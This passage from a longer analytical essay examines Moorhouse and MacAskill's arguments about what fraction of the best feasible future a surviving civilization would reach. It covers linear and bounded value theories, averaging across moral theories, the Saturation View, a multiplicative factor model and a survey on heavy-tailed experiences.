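MacAskill thinks, though, that the fraction is what matters for deciding what to work on. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who works for Forethought, argues in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026) that if we lose half the value of the future because we use only half of the resources in space well, the expected loss is as large as from a one-half chance of extinction, assuming that the future would otherwise be near-best. The arithmetic is correct, but many people would much rather waste half the resources than accept a one-half chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks that wasting half the resources is really the better prospect has to deny that it loses half the value.

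Moorhouse grants that there are coherent ways to be easygoing. In one example he listed in the thread, a person wants their own "neck of the woods" to be as they like it, and wants the rest of the universe to avoid anything morally repugnant. This person can expect other people's values to guide almost the entire future and still call it great. Moorhouse thinks such views may be less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

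Another participant in the thread accepted that near-best futures are a very narrow target, but doubted that we should aim for them. They compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea, and wanted to improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better ones. They thought it would probably end up somewhere very good in absolute terms but never reach the best place. They asked why we shouldn't prefer these reliable improvements if aiming for the best will probably fail too. This is a fair objection to the strategy of aiming for near-best futures, but it doesn't change the estimate of how far short of the best we would fall.

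Some readers expect no large shortfall. One commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* predicted that solving alignment would probably bring "near-optimal flourishing", since most people would like the idea of flourishing if they had long enough to think about it. Another replied that people's ideas of near-optimal flourishing probably differ a great deal. Nearly everyone might well agree to something like common-sense utopia, but a person with a linear view and an easygoing liberal disagree about whether it would be near-optimal.

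## How different theories of value change the answer

A person with a linear view and an easygoing liberal can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about what fraction of the possible value it achieves, because they disagree about how value grows with resources. Suppose a civilization builds a common-sense utopia in a tenth of the 10²² star systems within reach and leaves the others empty, while the best feasible future has one in every system. On a linear view, the civilization has achieved 10 percent of the best feasible value. But if value levels off, so that x such systems are worth x/(1 + x), then one is worth 0.5 and nine are worth 0.9. A tenth of the systems within reach are worth almost exactly 1, and so are all of them, so the civilization has achieved almost all of the best feasible value.

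Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if it rates a wide range of futures as close to the best, and "fussy" if it rates few that way. As a rough test, a view is fussy if the future has less than a 1 percent chance of being mostly great by its standards, assuming that civilization survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They argue that almost every plausible view is fussy.

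### When value grows in step with resources

On a linear view, a civilization has to use most of the resources within reach, in something close to the most valuable way, to achieve half the best feasible value. Using 70 percent of the resources 70 percent as well as possible achieves 49 percent of the best feasible value, just short of the half required for a mostly great future.

The strictness comes from separability, which means that each region of space adds to the total value independently of the others. Wasting the next galaxy is therefore just as large a loss no matter how well things go in the Milky Way. If value levels off instead, a civilization can make up for using its resources poorly by using more of them.

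A possible exception is a total utilitarian who cares most about a small chance of creating infinite value. They would try the most promising method first, so extra resources would help less and less. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this case but think such a view would still be very fussy, because civilization would have to pursue something very specific and unusual.

### A limit on the value of the whole universe

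Linear views favour gambles that many people find absurd. One way to avoid these gambles is to adopt a bounded view, on which total positive value can't exceed some limit. The most natural version limits the value of the universe as a whole. Even with that limit, a high fraction of the best achievable value is probably not easy to reach.

According to leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, so there are probably a vast number of alien civilizations, and anything people do adds very little to what already exists. On a levelling-off curve like the one above, humanity's contribution would then cover such a short stretch that the curve is almost straight there. If the rest of the universe already contains a million times as much value as humanity could ever add, the last galaxy we fill adds about 99.9998 percent as much as the first. Using a tenth of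 the resources therefore gets us about a tenth of the value we could have added, just as on a linear view.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, showed that something similar happens to a wide range of views that don't simply add up value. One example is average utilitarianism, on which a population is better if its average wellbeing is higher. If there is an enormous population that our choices can't affect, the average is nearly fixed, and each new person counts by how far their wellbeing is above or below it. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter in practice.

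This argument depends on what else exists. If we are alone in a finite universe, the value curve starts with our first contribution and can level off at a scale we could reach. If the universe is infinite and already contains infinite good, then on a bounded view we could be unable to add any value, and the fraction of the best achievable value we reach would have no clear meaning.

### A limit on the difference humanity makes

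An easygoing view therefore probably needs to apply the limit to the value of the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. The limit also has to be low enough for us to get near it. If approaching it would take far more than 10²² star systems, value is again almost linear across everything we could do.

If we care about the difference we make, we can end up preferring a plan that makes the universe as a whole a worse bet. Suppose aliens have produced either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. Plan A adds 5 units either way, for a total of 5 or 15. Plan B adds 16 units if the aliens produced nothing and none if they produced 10, for a total of 16 or 10. Plan B gives at least as good a chance as plan A of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. But if the limit is so low that a difference of 16 counts for less than twice a difference of 5, then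 a certain difference of 5 is better than a 50 percent chance of 16, and plan A ranks higher. Philosophers say that such a view violates stochastic dominance.

### Adding goods and bads

These views also have to combine good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering. Call the amount of good g, the amount of bad b, and the levelling-off function v. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads first and then applies the function:

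value = v(g − b)

Separate aggregation applies the function to each and then adds the results:

value = v(g) + v(−b)

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bads. They leave the function general. For illustration, let v(x) be x/(1 + x) for goods and its mirror image for bads, so that 1 unit of bad is worth −0.5:

| Future | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
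|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | v(9) = 0.90 | v(10) + v(−1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 |
| 5 goods, no bads | v(5) = 0.83 | v(5) = 0.83 |

The larger, slightly flawed future is better under joint aggregation, but under separate aggregation the smaller, flawless one is about twice as good, because the extra goods add almost nothing while the first bad counts heavily.

The effect is extreme at cosmic scale. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star is halfway to the limit on value, and that bads follow the same curve. A civilization then fills all 10²² star systems, with one part in 10²² bad and the rest good. The goods bring it almost to the limit of 1. The bads amount to one star system's worth, which subtracts at least 0.5, so the civilization barely reaches the mostly-great threshold at best. If bads have no limit and simply add up, one star system's worth can cancel the whole universe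 of goods. As a proportion of today's global wealth of $400 trillion, one part in 10²² is about four millionths of a cent. (Moorhouse and MacAskill give less than a ten-millionth of a cent, apparently by confusing dollars with cents.)

If one happy solar system already achieves half of all possible good, a universe full of them is worth only twice as much as one. A single solar system of misery can then easily offset half or more of that universe's value.

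The example also measures value against the theoretical limit, while Flourishing measures it against the best feasible future. If even that future contained some bads, the standard would be lower. On the curve above, a future with twice as many bads as the best feasible one would have at least half its value, but one with ten times as many could have as little as a tenth. So separate aggregation would still be fussy, but it wouldn't necessarily require a future with essentially no bads.

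Moorhouse and MacAskill think separate aggregation with no limit on bads is perhaps the least implausible bounded view. They distrust any limit on bads because, in a world already near that limit, a small good could justify adding a vast amount of suffering. Raising the limit on goods would make the view less sensitive to bads, but also closer to linear.

### The case for easygoing views

The remaining views aggregate goods and bads jointly and set a low limit on the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that these views are probably easygoing, since even a future with a substantial share of bads could be mostly great. But they consider them a narrow class with serious problems, including violations of stochastic dominance.

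Another problem is that a tiny change can greatly alter the future's value. If happy galaxies exactly balance a million galaxies of misery, the total value is zero, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star then makes the future mostly great. That seems wrong, since almost nothing has changed.

Such views may also favour extinction. If goods have a limit and bads don't, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a near-certainty of an excellent one. On the curve above, with bads adding up linearly, a 99.9 percent chance of a near-perfect future contributes about 1 to expected value, while a 0.1 percent chance of a future with 10,000 star systems' worth of net misery contributes −10. Extinction has a value of 0, so it would be better than taking that risk, unless aliens would settle the same space and do worse.

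The best defence of easygoing views starts from the fact that every alternative has problems too. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that philosophers have identified various sets of conditions that each seem compelling, and proved that no theory for comparing populations can satisfy every condition in any of these sets. The total view, for example, implies that for any population of excellent lives, some huge population of lives barely worth living would be better (the Repugnant Conclusion). It also favours extreme gambles. So even if an objection reveals a problem with easygoing views, a linear view could have worse problems.

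A defender can also fix some of these problems by adopting a view proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, which multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. Adding one happy solar system to a million balanced galaxies barely changes the average, so it has little effect on overall value. The defender would still have to apply the view only to the difference humanity makes, and it could still favour extinction if there is no limit on how much bad things count.

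The class of easygoing views may also be wider than it appears. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which value grows without limit but ever more slowly, because they expect such views to share the problems of both linear and bounded ones. Yet if the difference humanity makes is worth the logarithm of one plus the number of good star systems, filling a single average galaxy out of 20 billion achieves about 53 percent of the value of filling them all. This view is quite easygoing about scale, though it would still favour gambles on tiny chances of large enough prizes.

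A class of formulas can be narrow without being unlikely. If a considered preference for the happy solar system deserves some weight, so does a formula that fits it. The leaning towards extinction seems the hardest problem to accept, because most people attracted to easygoing views would find it at least as repellent as the gambles they wanted to avoid.

### Averaging across moral theories

Most people who think about this will end up unsure which view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill work through an example with three utilitarian views, each given a one-third probability. The numbers are made up:

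| Outcome | No limits (linear) | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The obvious approach is to average each row. Common-sense utopia gets (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, so it would be mostly great. (The essay then equates it with a 54 percent chance of the best feasible future, but the sum gives 53.3 percent.)

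That average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill give a good reason to doubt it. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, the best feasible future is then over a billion times better than it had seemed. If someone kept the value of that future fixed at 1, everything else on that view would shrink to less than a billionth of its former value. Learning that the universe is bigger would then lead them to give the linear view almost no weight, which seems backwards.

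One alternative is variance normalisation, which takes a probability distribution over outcomes and rescales each view's values so that all views have the same standard deviation. This stops any view from dominating just because its numbers are more spread out.

Another approach is to compare the views in pairs. The linear view and the view with a limit only on good both count bads linearly, so it is natural to assume that the same suffering is equally bad on both. It is also natural to assume that the best future is worth the same on the two bounded views, since they agree about every choice between good futures. To make the worst future equally bad on both views in the first pair, we have to multiply all the linear view's numbers by 10,000.

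Moorhouse and MacAskill test these methods on a choice between two options:

| Option | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

They used a spreadsheet with its own assumptions. A simpler calculation treats the near-best future as the best feasible one and dystopia as the worst, and uses the made-up values above. For variance normalisation, it also gives the four outcomes equal probability. Rescaling each result so that extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1 gives:

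| Method | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Variance normalisation | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With equal gaps, the small chance of dystopia makes the upside-focused option far worse than extinction. With pairwise comparison, the upside-focused option is about ten times as good as the safe one. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach the same verdicts on both methods. With variance normalisation, they find the safe option slightly better, while the simpler calculation favours the upside-focused one. The result under variance normalisation therefore depends on fairly arbitrary assumptions about how likely each outcome was to begin with.

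The value of common-sense utopia changes even more, from about half that of the best feasible future to less than a thousandth, although the three views and their probabilities stay the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that the fairest methods are fussy, because both variance normalisation and pairwise comparison give the gap between extinction and the best future more weight on the linear view than on either bounded view.

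Pairwise comparison brings back much of the problem that bounded views were meant to solve. With the same numbers, if someone gives the linear view only a 1 percent probability and splits the rest between the bounded views, common-sense utopia is still worth less than 1 percent of the best feasible future. A view they almost completely reject determines the answer, much as a tiny chance of a huge prize can determine the value of a gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the possible reply that, before knowing what the universe is like, someone with a linear view would want most influence in worlds where even more value is possible than in ours. On this reply, the linear view should have very little influence in our world.

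### The Saturation View and its critics

MacAskill's draft *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a bounded view, developed with Tarsney, on which variety matters in itself. On the total view, a civilization with fixed resources should find the most efficient kind of happy mind and make as many copies as it can. MacAskill thinks varied and excellent lives would be better than endless copies of the single best life.

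He pictures all possible kinds of experience as a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up a small area around it. The first few in an area make it much brighter, and near-copies eventually add very little. The value of a world w is the total light from good experiences minus the total from bad ones:

V(w) = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

Here s is a kind of experience, and I⁺ and I⁻ are the amounts of positive and negative wellbeing at or near it. The function φ rises from 0 towards 1 and levels off, C sets the most value each kind of experience can contribute, and μ measures the size of each region in the space of possible experiences. In a toy version with nine cells, copies of one life are worth less than 6 in total, however many there are, while a varied population can approach 9. In the full version, a single kind of life would realize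 value in only a tiny part of the space.

This makes the view fussy in a new way. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, says that if the view is right, eutopia is "a very narrow target". On this view, a future could contain only joyful and highly diverse lives and still achieve a small fraction of the possible value, because all of those lives were recognizably human and nobody created stranger kinds of mind.

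Some readers reject the starting point. One commenter on *The Saturation View*, a forum summary of the draft, argued that we double-count the boredom we imagine feeling in a world of copies, because the example already includes its effect on wellbeing. MacAskill replies that many people wouldn't choose to relive their best moment forever, even if they could never get bored. Another commenter objected that, under the view, a deep and happy life would add almost nothing if enough similar people already existed far away, and that one more person's torture could hardly matter for the same reason. The draft calls a version of the torture problem "cheap suffering", and treats the view's handling of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it.

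*Optimization and its Discontents*, published in 2026 by the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists, makes a more basic criticism. The institute agrees that varied lives are better than copies, but values variety because people need it to discover what is valuable. It draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit whom, so a society learns by letting people try different ones. It also cites Karl Popper's point that we can't anticipate today what we will only know tomorrow. A theorist who scores possible futures now has to guess what people will come to value, and the institute says MacAskill has built his map to fit his own intuitions.

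In the draft, MacAskill openly describes the map, by default, as mathematical structure chosen to produce the verdicts he wants, and he says he isn't claiming that anyone should believe the view outright. In a later comment, the Cosmos Institute author gave him credit for this and said the objection was to putting preferences into a formula and presenting the output as derived rather than chosen, not to theorizing itself.

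The critique overstates one problem with limiting how much suffering can count, which is that a billion tortured lives could count the same as a trillion. That would be true only near the limit. Forethought's draft suggests making the limit astronomically large, so a trillion tortured lives would ordinarily be about a thousand times as bad as a billion.

The two sides also agree more on what to do than on theory. MacAskill has said that committing today to a particular vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake, and he wants a society that keeps many options open and works out what is best through reflection. If the Cosmos Institute is right that nobody can yet rank possible futures, an estimate like 10 percent has a weak basis, but that is no reason to expect a higher figure. Mill's argument implies that a civilization that settled early on one way of life might never find out what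 it had missed.

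## Value as a product of many factors

A future can do well by almost every standard and still lose most of its value through one mistake, as in Bostrom's example of a rich machine civilization in which nothing is conscious. Moorhouse and MacAskill represent this with a toy model that multiplies several scores together:

V = X₁ × X₂ × … × X_N

V is the value of the future, and each X is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the civilization does on one issue, such as how it treats digital minds or divides up the stars. Every score in that range is equally likely, and the scores are independent, so a civilization that does well on one issue is no more likely to do well on another.

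A product of such scores cannot be higher than the lowest of them. MacAskill gives the example of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02. Raising the 0.03 to 1 would bring the product to 0.71, while raising the other five to 1 would bring it only to 0.03.

A civilization can also do badly without any disaster. Five scores of 0.5 multiply to 0.03, and five scores of 0.9 multiply to only 0.59.

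### What five factors imply

The average score on each factor is 0.5. When scores are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so the expected value with N factors is 2⁻ᴺ and halves with each added factor. For five factors, Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate an expected value of 1/32, or about 0.03, and a value of 0.034 for a future at the 75th percentile. They use the 99.9th percentile, 0.48, as the value of the best feasible future.

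Elsewhere in the same essay, they define the best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, which is higher. With five factors, the chance that V exceeds a level v is

P(V > v) = 1 − v(1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24), where t = −ln v.

This chance is one in ten thousand when v is about 0.64. Dividing 1/32 by 0.64 gives a Flourishing of about 4.9 percent, compared with 6.5 percent if the best feasible future were worth 0.48.

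The model's result is at the bottom of the 5–10 percent range, but this does little to confirm the estimate, because Moorhouse and MacAskill chose five factors as an example and give no argument for using five.

In the model, half of all futures achieve less than 1.5 percent of the best feasible value, and about 73 percent fall below the average. Only about 0.6 percent are mostly great, because a civilization that scored equally on all five issues would need roughly 0.8 on each. This share is just under the 1 percent limit in Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough test for a fussy view. With four issues instead of five, it would be about 1.5 percent, and the view would narrowly fail the test.

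### What happens if the assumptions change

The low figure depends heavily on multiplying the scores and on treating them as independent. Here is what happens to the same five scores under other assumptions:

| How the five scores combine | Expected value | Best feasible future | Flourishing | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.64 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
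| Multiplied, perfectly correlated | 0.17 | 1.00 | 17% | 13% |
| Two multiplied by the average of the other three, independent | 0.13 | 0.80 | 16% | 4% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.92 | 55% | 62% |

When the scores are perfectly correlated, a civilization gets the same score on every issue, and the value is that score to the fifth power, which averages 1/6. MacAskill points out that this is more than five times the expected value with independent scores, although the average score on each issue is the same. The expected value is higher because the high scores occur in the same futures. When scores are independent, a civilization that handles digital minds very well will often lose the benefit by getting something else wrong.

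The table recalculates the value of the best feasible future for each row. If that value stayed at 0.64, Flourishing would be 26 percent with perfectly correlated scores, and about 20 percent of futures would be mostly great.

MacAskill concludes from this that it could be better for one decision-maker to settle all the important issues than for many people to settle one each, even if the single decision-maker did somewhat worse on each issue on average. With five factors, that person's average score could fall from 0.5 to about 0.36 before the advantage disappeared. But MacAskill generally prefers to spread power widely, and he says the argument needs careful handling because centralized power has such a terrible record. The calculation assumes that one person's scores would all rise and fall together, though a ruler might make wise decisions about space and still treat digital minds cruelly.

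Scores could move together even without a dictator, because a society that reasons well and corrects its mistakes would probably do better on many issues at once. This affects where effort is best spent. Suppose we could add a total of 0.25 to the average scores on the five issues. Adding it all to one issue would raise the expected value from 0.031 to 0.047, while adding 0.05 to each would raise it to 0.050. The difference is small, but a reform that improves every score has a further advantage if it also makes high scores more likely to occur together.

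The estimate of Flourishing also depends on the assumption that every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If a surviving civilization were certain to score at least 0.5 on each issue, with every score from 0.5 to 1 equally likely, Flourishing would be about 29 percent. Nobody has measured these scores, so it is hard to justify treating a score of 0.1 as just as likely as 0.9.

People may also deliberately aim for high scores. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against concluding that the expected value of the future must be close to zero just because few futures are mostly great. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them and make sure that the wings, engine and controls work together. The toy model leaves out such effort, so its 4.9 percent is at best an estimate of what happens when nobody tries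 very hard to reach the best outcome.

### Which goods multiply

Multiplying scores treats everything that matters as a strong complement to everything else. Complements, such as left and right shoes, are each worth much more with the other. With substitutes, such as butter and margarine, plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other.

Multiplication fits some combinations of factors well. On a linear view, a civilization's value is the amount of resources it uses multiplied by how much good it gets from each unit. A civilization that uses up its resources too quickly has less left to use well, so patience and good values multiply. If only conscious beings can have good lives, the number of machines might also multiply with the share that are conscious.

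The case is weaker for happiness, autonomy and diversity, which Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest could multiply. They say that a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of ideal, and so could a future of many kinds of happy engineered drones. That seems plausible, but if diversity were a factor and the clones scored zero on it, their future would be worth no more than extinction. Most people who value diversity would probably say that the clones' future lacked something important, perhaps half the possible value, but was still worth a great deal. Adding the goods together, or giving diversity a minimum score above zero, would fit that judgment better.

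Moorhouse and MacAskill also give the example of someone who has good relationships, plenty of money and good physical health, but suffers from severe depression. That person is one problem away from one of the best lives available today, yet their wellbeing may be much closer to an average person's. This shows that one problem can greatly reduce wellbeing, but not that the parts of a good life multiply, since the same thing would happen if wellbeing were a sum in which mental health counted for a lot.

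To tell the two apart, we would have to ask how much an improvement in one area is worth when another is going badly. If the parts multiply, a new friendship does less for someone in chronic pain than for someone in good health. If they add up, it does the same for both. If friendship makes pain easier to bear, it does more for the person in pain, so friendship and health are partial substitutes. All three seem to happen in real life. Severe depression can stop a person from enjoying anything, while a close friend can make a painful illness much easier to live with.

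Some of the possible mistakes on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list also seem more like separate losses than factors. One is failing to engage in acausal trade, in which distant civilizations that can never contact each other cooperate based on what each expects the other to do. A civilization that never tried this would miss the gains from trade, but its own people's lives would be no worse. Suffering is different again, because it subtracts from the total and can make it negative, which is impossible for a product of scores between 0 and 1.

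Mistakes in different places may also add up rather than multiply. Suppose one galaxy has sad but free inhabitants and another has happy slaves. On a linear view, slavery in the second galaxy does not reduce the value of the first, though happiness and freedom could still multiply within each galaxy. If galaxies made mistakes independently, the expected total value would be the same as if they all made the same mistakes, but the actual total would be much more likely to fall close to it.

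A realistic model would therefore probably multiply some scores and add others. The third row of the table shows one simple version, in which Flourishing is 16 percent, more than three times the original figure.

### Why many factors produce a lognormal distribution

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

ln V = ln X₁ + ln X₂ + … + ln X_N

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent terms is usually close to normally distributed, as long as no single term dominates. If ln V is normal, V is lognormal, with most outcomes bunched at low values and a few far higher. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ln V has a mean of −N and a variance of N, so the typical value of V is roughly e⁻ᴺ. As N grows, this shrinks faster than the average, 2⁻ᴺ, so the average depends more and more on a few unusually good futures.

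Moorhouse and MacAskill note that wealth is roughly lognormal, which would fit a model where wealth is the product of several advantages. People who do well on all of them, including luck, end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. The study they cite for this covers incomes in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and income is much less unequal than wealth. The distribution of money today is also weak evidence about how moral goods combine.

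The lognormal approximation also fails in the upper tail, where accuracy matters most for calculating Flourishing. With five factors, it puts the 99.99th percentile at about 27, but the true figure is 0.64, and no future in the model can exceed 1. Calculating Flourishing from the approximation would give about 0.3 percent instead of 4.9 percent.

### How many factors are there?

Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss about thirteen issues that a future society could get wrong, and say that the list is far from complete. If each were an independent factor, Flourishing would be about 0.4 percent, less than a tenth of its value with five factors. Some critics argue that hundreds of factors would reduce the expected value of the future to about 10⁻²⁰. In the model, 66 factors are enough to reduce it to 10⁻²⁰, and 200 factors reduce it to about 10⁻⁶⁰.

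But the number of factors depends on how we divide up the issues. Suppose the treatment of digital minds is one factor with an average score of 0.5. If we split it into welfare and political rights, and each independently averages 0.5, their product averages 0.25, although nothing in the world has changed. To keep the average product at 0.5, the two scores would have to average about 0.71 each. With ten scores, each would have to average about 0.93.

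A long list of issues therefore doesn't by itself imply a tiny expected value. Two hundred independent issues with an average score of 0.99 would still leave 13 percent of the value. To justify an estimate of 10⁻²⁰, someone would have to show that there are 66 separate issues, that each removes half the value on average, and that doing well on some doesn't make a civilization more likely to do well on others. The last condition is especially hard to believe. Several issues, such as population ethics, the nature of wellbeing and the importance of diversity, are questions of moral philosophy that a thoughtful society would probably consider together. Another issue, locking in values without proper reflection, would affect the scores on nearly all the others.

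The 10⁻²⁰ figure also measures value against perfection, a score of 1 on every issue. Flourishing measures it against the best feasible future, which gets worse as the number of factors grows:

| Independent factors | Expected value | Best feasible future | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0006 | 0.2% |
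| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻³⁰ | 10% |

As the number of factors grows, flourishing falls at first, but by a hundred factors it is back up to 10 percent. With 200, the expected value would be several hundred thousand times that of the best feasible future, because nearly all the expected value would come from futures much rarer than one in ten thousand, which lie above the 99.99th percentile. That percentile is a sensible standard for the best feasible future when there are a handful of factors, but it stops being useful when there are hundreds.

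The researcher Carl Shulman raised a related problem in a comment on MacAskill and finm's forum summary. If value depends on a great many factors, there is a lot to gain in theory, but whatever we fix, civilization will still get many other things wrong. A tenfold improvement from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum achieves almost nothing. Shulman thinks far more is at stake in worlds where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically. The most useful work might then be preventing a catastrophe, such as a permanent dictatorship, that would stop an otherwise successful civilization.

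MacAskill replied that this is right for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. He also suggested working on worlds that already have all but one factor right. In the five-factor model, perfecting one score when the other four are unknown raises the expected value by about 0.03. If the other four are already perfect, the gain is 0.5, sixteen times as much.

The same reasoning applies to someone who doesn't know how many factors there are. If five and 66 are equally likely, the expected value is about 1/64, half the five-factor figure, because the 66-factor case adds practically nothing. This assumes that a perfect future is equally valuable in both cases, which is reasonable if the uncertainty is about what people will do, such as whether they will get most issues right together. If the uncertainty is about which moral theory is correct, MacAskill thinks it would be a big mistake to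 give perfection the same value on every theory.

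## Why a few outcomes might hold most of the value

Multiplying many factors can produce a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare extreme cases account for a large share of the total or the average. Two claims about the future rely on this idea. The first is that a few uses of resources, such as a star's energy, might produce far more value per unit than nearly all the others. The second is that a few of the futures open to a surviving civilization might account for most of its expected value. Someone can accept the first claim and still reject the second.

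### From uses of resources to whole futures

On a linear view, the value of a future is the sum of the value that each unit of resources produces. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that some single arrangement of matter and energy must then produce the most value per unit of resources, and that the best possible future would contain as many copies of it as possible. They don't claim to know what it is, but it might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They think it very plausible that only a small fraction of the ways to use resources would produce even half as much value per unit as the best one.

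Suppose the best use of resources produces a thousand times as much value per unit of resources as everything else a civilization does. If the civilization puts 5 percent of its resources into that use, it achieves 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent of the possible value, and 98 percent of what it achieves comes from that use. When the best use is this much more valuable than the rest, the fraction of possible value achieved is roughly the share of resources that goes to it.

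But if the share were 5 percent in every possible future, all futures would be equally good. The best feasible future is defined as a percentile of possible futures, so it would be no better than the rest, and Flourishing would be 100 percent. For a few futures to hold most of the value, the share has to be tiny in most futures and large in a few. That could happen if one ideology or government spread everywhere and used every galaxy in the same way. If billions of independent groups instead picked uses at random, their good and bad choices would mostly average out, and nearly all futures would be about equally good.

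A near-best future is easier to reach on bounded views, which put an upper limit on value. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that on these views a civilization could use its resources well only rarely and still get close to that limit. If value levels off after a few thousand well-used star systems, a civilization that uses only one in a billion of its 10²² systems well still has ten trillion good ones.

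### Wealth, cities and health programmes

Much of the evidence for heavy tails is by analogy. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth, city sizes, the popularity of creative works and citations of scientific papers all have heavy-tailed distributions. They think the same is true of the cost-effectiveness of consumer goods and of global health programmes, and for the health programmes they cite Toby Ord's 2013 essay on cost-effectiveness.

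The health comparison is the closest because it concerns how much good each dollar does. If one programme prevents a hundred times as much illness per dollar as another, a donor who splits a budget evenly between them does about half the good the money could have done. If only one of a hundred programmes is that good, an even split achieves about 2 percent.

But some of the spread in published estimates is measurement error, and the programme with the highest estimate probably owes part of its lead to luck. The real differences also depend on what people still lack. A cheap vaccine does far more good where children are dying without it than it does once everyone has it. Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim is about things that are valuable in themselves, which might not vary in the same way. Wealth and city size are even weaker analogies, because money earns more money and big cities attract newcomers,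 but no similar process obviously increases happiness per unit of energy.

Donors can also read the estimates and fund the best programmes. With a heavy tail, a careless choice can lose much of the available value, but people also have a strong reason to look for the best option.

### The survey of intense experiences

People's reports of their own lives give more direct evidence. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

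The survey is from *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023). Valence here means how good or bad an experience feels, and they hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they collected 110 responses through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They discarded 13 that seemed to come from bots or people who weren't answering seriously, which left 97 adults aged 21 to 64.

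Respondents described their most pleasurable and most painful experiences and rated them on sliders from 0 to 10. They also typed in how many times more intense the top experience was than the second most intense. The median usable answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy infer a wide range from this because only a few more doublings would span a factor of a hundred. They say about six, but six doublings give only 64, so it would take seven. They also didn't ask about mild experiences, so the survey can't show whether equally large steps exist lower down.

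It is also unclear what respondents meant by "twice as intense". Someone who rated two experiences at 10 and 8 on the slider implied a ratio of 1.25, but might then have typed 2. Over 85 percent typed a larger ratio than their slider ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze extreme experiences together at the top of a 0–10 scale. Alternatively, many people may say "twice as good" when they mean "clearly better". The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that exaggeration and poor memory could affect the answers.

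They also simulated people whose experiences followed either a normal or a lognormal distribution, and the lognormal fitted the answers better. But they first rescaled all the results to run from 0 to 1, so they compared the shapes of the distributions and ignored the size of the ratios. With the spread they chose, the best of a thousand lognormal experiences would typically be only about 1.2 times as intense as the second best.

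Even if one experience is accurately rated twice as intense as another, it might not be twice as valuable. On the gamble scale, someone's best experience is worth twice their second best only if a 50 percent chance of the best and a 50 percent chance of nothing is exactly as good as the second best for certain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy didn't ask about gambles, though they recommend surveys on how many pleasant days people would trade for one superb day. Their survey also leaves out how hard an experience is to bring about. Becoming a parent might be the best experience of someone's life, but nobody can arrange to have it every day.

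The survey has had little independent support. The Qualia Research Institute's *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* reaches a similar conclusion, but it draws on the same pilot study, which the institute funded. It also cites people who developed pain scales. One of them, the creator of an index of insect stings, says that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting. This estimate comes from someone with unusual experience, but it is only one person's judgment.

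### How much pleasure a joule could buy

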